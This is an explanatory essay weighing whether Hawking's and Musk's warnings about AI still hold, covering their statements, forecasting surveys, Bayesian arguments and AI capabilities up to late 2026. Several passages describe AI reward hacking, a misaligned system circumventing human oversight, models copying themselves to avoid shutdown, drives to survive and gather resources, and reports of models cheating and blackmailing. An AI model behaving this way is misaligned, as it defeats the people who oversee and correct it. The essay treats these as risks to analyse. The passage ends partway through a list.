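# Do Hawking's and Musk's Warnings About AI Still Hold?

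## What Hawking, Musk and others warned of

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding speech, recognising a face or planning a route. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began to warn publicly that machines might surpass people, escape human control and destroy human civilisation. A number of scientists and businesspeople gave similar warnings. Chinese writers use the set phrase 人工智能威胁论, or "AI threat theory", for this view.

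Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher. They mostly gave their warnings a few sentences at a time, in interviews, talks and social media posts. Many people know the warnings only from headlines, but the full record is longer and more hedged.

### Some terms

Most of today's AI systems are built around a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The model contains a very long list of numbers. Developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model, for instance, is trained to predict the next word of a text. Much of the worry about AI starts from the fact that developers choose the examples and the measure of error but don't write the resulting behaviour, and can't simply read it from the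 numbers afterwards.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools, to finish a task. Hawking gave the textbook definition, "systems that perceive and act in some environment", in a 2017 video address to a technology conference in Beijing, which the Chinese science outlet zhishifenzi published in full. Today an agent is usually a model running in a loop. It receives a goal, picks an action (search the web, run some code), receives the result and picks again. A system that books a flight and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to book one barely qualifies.

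Developers can also train a system by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. They write a rule that awards points, let the system try things, and adjust it so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely next time. Nobody tells the system how to earn the points, which is both the method's strength and its weakness. Wang (王, 2020) retells a well-known case in *人工智能风险研究*, a survey of AI risks from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. Circling in one spot earned more reward than racing, so the boat circled, caught fire and rammed other boats. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

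*Alignment* is how well an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers and users intend. The circling boat was badly aligned but did no harm outside the game. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of what could wipe people out, outlines the scenario that worries people, in which a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it. The system then does something like altering the Earth's environment on a large scale, with human extinction as a side effect. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off such a system.

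Hawking used the phrase *full AI* to mean AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas. Most people in the field now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work.

### Hawking, 2014 to 2018

Hawking's warnings began with a newspaper article tied to the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who turns into a superhuman machine. The Independent printed the article, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May 2014. The headline names only Hawking, but he wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and two physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The text was already circulating in April, when the blogger Wei quoted a long passage from it in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

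Hawking and three co-authors made the most carefully argued of these warnings. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. A machine with superhuman ability could then repeatedly improve its own design. Such technology might outsmart financial markets, out-manipulate human leaders, or develop weapons that people cannot understand. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but its long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it at all. They also warned of nearer problems, including weapons that choose their own targets and economic upheaval. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would prepare, yet almost nobody outside a handful of non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

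Hawking's best-known warning came seven months later, on 2 December 2014, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, was getting a new system from Intel with word prediction from the keyboard company SwiftKey. When he was asked about the upgrade, he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He argued that full AI would take off by itself and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

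At a London conference in May 2015, Hawking said that computers would overtake humans at some point within the next 100 years, according to BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015). By October he was more cautious about dates in his answers to questions from the public on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that people should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. One questioner asked whether he was talking about the machine learning of the day or about preparing early for something distant. He replied, "The latter," so the weaknesses of 2015 systems would not have counted against his warning.

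Hawking's Reddit answers also contain his best explanation of how AI could become dangerous. A teacher of AI complained that the press made him sound like a believer in evil robots. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said, and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. He added that any goal gives a very intelligent system a reason to survive and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal, a point he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. If AI ever became better than people at designing AI, he said, the result might be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds a snail's.

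Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. It adds little on AI. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (De Haldevang, 2018) quotes a passage that repeats his Reddit answer about competence almost word for word, along with a warning that AI might one day form "a will of its own" that conflicts with what people want. Hawking had used that line in Beijing the year before. The science writer Michael Brooks, in a review discussed in *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (Mind Matters, 2018), found the remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", which is fair, since Hawking had been making such remarks for four years.

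### Musk, 2014 to 2017

Musk's warnings are shorter and more forceful. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in an AI company, Vicarious, partly to keep an eye on the field, because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes his Twitter post of 2 August: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Musk also posted that humans might turn out to be the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", a remark that *Did Humans Summon the AI Demon?* revisits a decade later. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function.

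Musk gave his most famous warning on 24 October 2014, at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, when an audience member asked him about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports his answer that, if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, comparing AI developers to a man in a story who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. A few weeks later, in a comment on the website Edge.org, he wrote that the danger was five years away, or ten at most.

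On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to US state governors at their meeting in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk treats jobs as the lesser problem. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed some people within society, while AI endangered society as a whole. He therefore wanted regulators to act before AI caused harm, instead of waiting until afterwards as they normally do. He also said that any company whose competitors are building AI must build it too or be crushed, so no company can slow down alone. Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado said afterwards that the room had been silent, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*.

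There is little argument in Musk's speech to the governors. He told them that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should be worried, but they had to take his word for it. He did not explain how a capable machine would become deadly, whereas Hawking did. Musk's point about competition does not appear in Hawking's best-known statements.

### Where the argument came from

Others gave similar warnings decades before Hawking and Musk. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computing, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that the catastrophes of fairy tales could really happen, because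 people may be unable to interfere effectively with a machine once they have started it. Wang's history of the debate begins with that article. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. *Trust and Cooperation* traces Good's idea through the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who took it up in 1993, to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

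Hawking and Musk acknowledged these debts. The article in The Independent names Good and Vinge, and Musk's tweet about nukes begins by recommending Bostrom's book. The two men brought these ideas a larger audience. By December 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), their comments and Bostrom's book had the media "buzzing" with the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed similar concern soon afterwards. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) quotes him as agreeing with Musk "and some others" and being puzzled that some people were not concerned.

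### What the headlines left out

The Associated Press reported the BBC interview in *Hawking* (2014) under the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind." The article itself also reported that Hawking had called the primitive AI of the day useful. The device he used to speak relied on it.

Hawking expressed hope in nearly everything he said about AI. The four scientists wrote in May 2014 that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", with the end of war, disease and poverty in mind, before adding that it might also be the last. The phrase "best or worst thing" to happen to humanity appears in that article, the Reddit answers, the Beijing speech and the posthumous book. The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* acknowledges that Hawking made the same point in October 2016 at the launch of a Cambridge centre for research on the future of intelligence.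 A year later, at the Web Summit in Portugal, he said that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know." The Week's *Stephen Hawking* prints that quotation under a headline about AI destroying humanity.

Hawking's 2017 Beijing speech borrows from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot and the optimist in the BBC's 2014 article. Carpenter had said that we can't know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or destroy us. Hawking lists the same possibilities in nearly the same words, as his own view. The pessimist and the optimist of 2014 therefore largely agreed on what could happen. They differed over how long people would stay in charge, about which Hawking said he was "not so sure".

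Editors are not to blame for all of this. Hawking did say the sentence about the end of the human race, and in Beijing he repeated it, then apologised for possibly having frightened his listeners. He also gave an example that changes its meaning somewhat, "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons". Building and launching weapons on purpose is *misuse*, harm that people do deliberately with AI, which is a different danger from a machine that escapes its makers. Musk's MIT answer included "If I were to guess" and "probably", but the headline left them out. Both men said that a catastrophe could happen, but neither said it was inevitable.

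### Who calls it a theory

The label "AI threat theory" is a translation of the Chinese 人工智能威胁论, in which 人工智能 means artificial intelligence, 威胁 means threat, and 论 means a theory or thesis. Such labels are easy to form in Chinese, and "China threat theory" is a familiar example. English has no equivalent set phrase, and writers in English tend to speak of "existential risk from AI".

*人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (Zhu 祝, 2017), a news piece in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, treats the term as familiar to readers and names Musk and Hawking as the leading examples. It places both men firmly on the side opposed to developing AI, which is a misreading, since Hawking wanted AI's benefits and Musk was investing in it. Its evidence for Hawking's view is an article about AI taking middle-class jobs, so the term was coming to cover unemployment as well as extinction.

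People often use the phrase for a view they oppose. Zhu reports that the engineer John Cioffi told a Chinese internet conference in July 2017 that there was no need to worry about it yet. Li's philosophy paper *Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), whose original title is the Chinese phrase, tries to refute the view. Li argues that an AI could threaten human survival only if it had emotions, and that giving it emotions would probably mean simulating a whole brain, which may be computationally infeasible. Hawking's point about competence doesn't depend on AI having emotions, so Li's argument doesn't refute it. Li still recommends precautions, because the harm would be so great if the view were true.

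AI threat theory in the narrower sense is the view that advanced AI could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, whoever builds it. It is unrelated to the similar-sounding "China AI threat" narrative, a phrase the Chinese newspaper Global Times uses in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) for American warnings about Chinese technology.

### The five claims

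That view is really several claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the next. AI could surpass people at most work without ever speeding up its own improvement, for example, and people could lose control of a system without anyone dying. In the words of the two men, the claims are these:

1. AI can surpass people. Musk to the governors in 2017: "Robots will do everything better than us."
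2. AI can speed up its own improvement. Hawking on Reddit in 2015: once AI is better than humans at AI design, it can "recursively improve itself without human help".
3. Its goals may conflict with ours. Hawking, in the same answers: "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble."
4. People may lose control of it. Hawking in Beijing in 2017: the main long-term concern is "the potential loss of control of AI systems".
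5. The result would be catastrophic. Musk to the governors: AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

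## What it would take for the warnings to hold or to be out of date

Whether the warnings still hold depends on how much Hawking and Musk claimed. It would take different evidence to refute the claim that AI could destroy us than to refute the claim that it will do so by 2030.

### Possible, likely or near

The weakest version of the warning is that a catastrophe is possible. A stronger version is that one is likely unless people act to prevent it. One can also warn that it is near, with or without an exact date.

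In his most famous sentence about AI, Hawking claimed only that it "could" end the human race. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the chapter on AI in his last book, he writes that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". That condition makes the outcome depend on what people do, but he still gives no odds. Musk, in a 2014 comment on Edge.org, warned that the danger was near and gave a deadline.

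The same evidence can support one version of the warnings and weaken another. If a laboratory caught a model copying itself to another computer to avoid being switched off, a catastrophe would look more possible, but it could still be three years away or sixty. If AI progress stalled for two decades, anyone who had said the danger was near would be wrong, but the stall would not weaken the claim that it was possible.

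People who disagree about AI risk often disagree mainly about how near the danger is. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks of reading and argument, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

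The two groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Some of that agreement comes from asking about a wider set of disasters. But the groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

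### Refuted, superseded or lucky

A warning can go out of date in two ways. It is *refuted* if a claim it depends on proves false. Hawking's would be refuted if, for example, very capable AI reliably adopted its makers' goals without anyone having to work at it.

A warning is *superseded* if the danger is real but another description fits it better. Doctors once blamed malaria on bad air from swamps. They were right that people who lived near swamps fell ill, and draining the swamps helped, but mosquitoes were spreading the disease. People can drop their precautions if a warning is refuted, but if it is superseded they need different ones, such as a bed net instead of a closed window.

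Some critics of the AI threat theory are in effect arguing that it is out of date. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the idea that AI will inevitably kill everyone, but they argue that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The three have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

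A warning that comes true was *far-sighted* only if it was right for reasons that proved sound; otherwise it was lucky. If two countries destroyed civilisation in a war that they started on purpose and fought with AI weapons, Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race would look prophetic. But his main argument would have had nothing to do with it, because no machine would have redesigned itself or pursued a goal of its own. He would instead deserve credit for his separate warning about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

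Musk gave fewer reasons that anyone could check, but Business Insider quotes one from a Vanity Fair conference in 2014. He imagined an AI assigned to get rid of email spam that decides the best way is to get rid of humans. This example illustrates Hawking's point about competence, so if that point is sound, Musk was far-sighted too.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose a sign warns that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne truck. If only cars cross the bridge for ten years and nothing happens, we still don't know whether the warning is right.

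Hawking's warning is conditional in the same way. It is about what may happen if people build AI that is better than they are at designing AI, and do so before they have learned to control it. No such system existed when he gave the warning, and the absence of a catastrophe before one exists can't refute him.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Start with the odds that a claim is true. Then multiply them by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

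new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at 1-to-1 odds on the warning that a future kind of AI will be dangerous. If that AI doesn't exist yet, a decade without an AI disaster is about 95% likely whether the warning is true or false. The ratio of these likelihoods is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1 at the end of the decade.

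A quiet decade counts against a dated forecast but doesn't change the odds on the undated warning. Suppose a serious event by 2024 had a 90% chance if the forecaster was right about AI and a 20% chance otherwise. A quiet decade then had a 10% chance if the forecaster was right and an 80% chance if not. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, so even odds that the forecaster was right fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. If the forecast had given the event only a 50% chance, the ratio would be 0.50 ÷ 0.80 and the odds would fall less, to 5 to 8, or about 38%.

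Uneventful years should begin to count against Hawking as AI systems come closer to the kind he described. How soon they do depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the one Barnett and colleagues mainly criticize, expect AI to go abruptly from being too weak to kill everyone to being able to succeed if it tried, so engineers get only one try. On that view, we can learn little from uneventful years before the change. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period instead, and they compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If they are right, people will see problems while there is still time to fix them, and an uneventful middle period would be real evidence of safety.

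Their harsher complaint is that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. One can always reply that the AI is only pretending to be nice, just as one can always say that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office.

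I think the complaint is half right.

Under Bayes' rule, if seeing something would raise the odds of a claim, then not seeing it must lower them, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models cheating and blackmailing as support for their theory, so they can't also dismiss years of good behaviour as noise. But good behaviour by today's chatbots counts against a warning only to the extent that the warning predicted bad behaviour from systems this weak. Hawking made no such prediction, so years without bad behaviour can't support his warning either. Its support has to come from argument or from tests on weaker systems.

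The two groups in the 2023 exercise did find a test that mattered to both. One of their strongest questions was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be less worried if years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the best such questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

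Sometimes a predicted disaster doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that the machines would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent years fixing the software, 1 January 2000 passed with few serious problems, and many people concluded that the warning had been a false alarm. Telling a heeded warning from a false one requires looking at what people fixed and what happened where they didn't. Countries that spent much less on repairs also had few failures, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

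### Scoring the dated forecasts

Musk's Edge.org comment of November 2014 is the clearest case of a warning with a deadline. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was in "the five year timeframe", and added, "10 years at most." The comment disappeared within minutes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed it was genuine but said he had meant to email it privately to Edge's founder, John Brockman. The comment was therefore an unguarded guess, though probably a good guide to what he believed.

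Musk's five years ended in November 2019 and his ten in November 2024. Business Insider printed his comment under a headline about killer robots, which the comment never mentions. Musk said he was not referring to "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task, and the rest of the comment is about AI companies hoping to keep bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping onto the internet. If he was forecasting the escape of a superintelligence, the forecast failed, because nobody had built one by November 2024.

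Musk's literal wording is looser, because he said that the *risk* of something dangerous happening fell within ten years, and a risk can exist without anything happening. He also set no threshold for "seriously dangerous". In May 2024 an interim report published by the UK government listed fraud, scams and large-scale disinformation among the harms that people could do with general-purpose AI, and noted that experts disagreed about the risk of losing control. A generous reader could take that as showing the forecast came true. So the forecast is wrong on the natural reading and too vague to score on the literal one, and the fall to 1 to 8 applies only to the natural reading.

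Musk's next deadline was for AI's abilities. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, notes that Musk had previously said 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI forecasts, offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says the forecast didn't come true.

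That verdict is right if "smarter" means better at mental work in general. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but people still beat it at many other things at the end of that year. If "smarter" just means knowing more facts than any one person, chatbots were already smarter before Musk spoke. In the same answer, he guessed that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years. Nobody can check that guess because there is no known way to measure sentient compute.

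Musk has moved the date several times since. In late 2025 he said that his company xAI might reach AGI in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), which also notes that AGI has no agreed definition. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be by the end of 2027 (World Economic Forum transcript). By September he was saying that AI could master every field by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026).

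Musk's 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029 is still open. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Although his predicted dates have slipped, the latest is still earlier than 2029. In July 2026 he gave a new warning with a deadline, telling The Economist that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten years, according to a forum user's summary, SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Unless someone settles what "in control" means before 2036, this warning will be as hard to judge as the first.

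Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so Musk's missed dates don't show that it is slow. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance of arriving by the time it did, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. With 38 of the tournament's 172 questions settled, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. This is weak evidence, because many of the settled questions concerned rare events or slow trends, on which predicting no change did well, but it gives no support to the idea that a bad record on dates makes someone wrong about the danger.

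Hawking's 2015 forecast that computers would overtake humans within 100 years has a much later deadline, 2115. It could come true at any time before then, so it can't be proved wrong until that date. The quotation comes from a trade-press report. CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) prints it with a word missing, and Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) gives it in full.

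He is more careful in his posthumous chapter, where he says computers are only "likely" to overtake humans within a hundred years, and only if they keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months. If the doubling stops, the forecast no longer applies, but that wouldn't make it wrong. He doesn't specify in either version what computers must be able to do to count as having overtaken people. The forecast is also not very daring, since even the sceptics of 2023, who thought an AI catastrophe this century very unlikely, gave a 90% chance that something close to what he forecast would happen by 2100.

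## Can machines surpass human ability?

### The argument from physics

The claim that machines can surpass people has the shortest argument of the five. The 2014 article in The Independent fits it into one sentence about arrangements of particles. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote that article, later told The Guardian that intelligence is "simply a kind of information processing formed by elementary particles moving around", in an interview that MIT News quotes. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

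1. The human brain is a physical system, and human intelligence is something that this system does.
2. The brain is intelligent because of how its particles are arranged to process information.
3. No law of physics makes the brain's arrangement the best possible one.
4. So a machine with a better arrangement could be more intelligent than a person.

The third step is easy to accept. The brain evolved under limits that have nothing to do with thinking well and don't apply to a data centre. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about twenty watts. Most scientists also accept the first step, though someone who believes that the mind is partly non-physical will reject it, and the main dispute is over the second.

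Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a more intelligent machine is possible. It doesn't show whether or when people will work out how to build one. A Moon landing was also physically possible in 1500, but nobody knew how to achieve it.

### Does a machine have to think?

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, disputed the second step, calling it an intellectual shortcut to say that brains and computation are the same thing. He explained that researchers in the 1940s used a very rough model of the neuron to work out how hardware might compute, and that decades later people were using the computer as a model of the brain. Brooks would not believe that anyone could simulate a human cortex within 50 years until he saw a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce everything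 the worm does.

If Brooks's doubt is justified, a weaker form of the argument from physics still holds. The brain would still be matter, and some other arrangement of matter could surpass it. But that arrangement might not be a digital computer, so the argument would have little bearing on AI as people now build it.

The philosopher John Searle published a more famous objection in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching symbols to symbols. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

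Searle's Chinese room argument would not refute the warning even if it were correct. Searle assumes that the room gives fluent answers and denies only that there is understanding behind them, while the warning depends only on what machines can do. A machine that outsmarts financial markets takes the same money from other traders whether or not it is conscious.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and researchers could test whether a machine meets it by giving the machine that work.

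Brooks (2015) warns in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* against judging a machine's general ability by its performance on one task. He calls "intelligence" a suitcase word, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds many meanings. It is safe to assume that a chess grandmaster can also explain the rules to a child, but not that a chess program can. One spectacular result is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can surpass people in general, and finding out requires tests of many kinds of work.

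### Overpopulation on Mars

In the years just after Hawking's and Musk's warnings, AI researchers usually replied that such machines were too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the version people remember. He said in early 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might well have that problem one day, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought an evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

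Ng had a technical reason. Translation programs of the time had processed far more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He repeated the Mars line at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, but *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did expect advanced robots to take people's jobs.

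Brooks was at least as dismissive. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, we would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within the next 30 years. He also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than amateurs and a great many of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that no one knows when it will arrive. That is a fair conclusion, but it also applies to his own estimate of centuries.

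Researchers gave much earlier dates in surveys than Ng or Brooks did. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 did. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only seven respondents said the chance would never reach 50%.

Many of those 170 were likely to be optimistic about AI, since 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. But the survey also went to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and the median estimate for the 50% chance was 2050 among the 29 who replied. So the choice of respondents accounts for a difference of about ten years.

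Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that such surveys gave the wrong impression and ran his own in March 2016. It went to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, it asked one question, which was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in the sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied:

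| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that most experts did not see AI as a threat, although his survey had not asked them about threats. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2014 article with Hawking, was one of the 54 people who answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed this out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive,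 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The Rutherford story doesn't fully support Dafoe and Russell's argument, because eminent people have also dismissed many things that never happened. Their better point is that a distant danger can still need work now, as climate change does.

How soon to start work on AI safety depends on how long that work will take. The World Economic Forum article of December 2014 made this argument even though its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's survey was then 26 years away, so if the safety work takes 30 years, 2014 was already a little late to begin.

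### What AI could do by the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and nobody had been able to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

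The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Referees couldn't read that much, so they rely on the checking program, which rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

According to *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had already solved other important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In some cases the person instructing the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

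To test how well AI agents do the ordinary calculations of theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published calculation about a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four spacetime dimensions instead of five. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

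Each problem had a numerical answer that nobody could guess, so a program could mark the results. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Without web search it solved 46. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists rechecked and found that the model's answers were correct and their own solutions had subtle errors. The one problem it missed with web search was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

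Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The best models can therefore work across more of physics than any individual physicist, and they calculate as well as the specialists do in their own fields.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to most people's jobs. It uses 240 freelance projects, mostly past work bought from professionals on the hiring site Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over 100 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files the professional had and has to hand in finished work.

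Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and give it one of three marks:

- 1 if it is worse, so that a reasonable client would not accept it
- 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work and the client would accept it
- 3 if the client would accept it and it is better than the professional's

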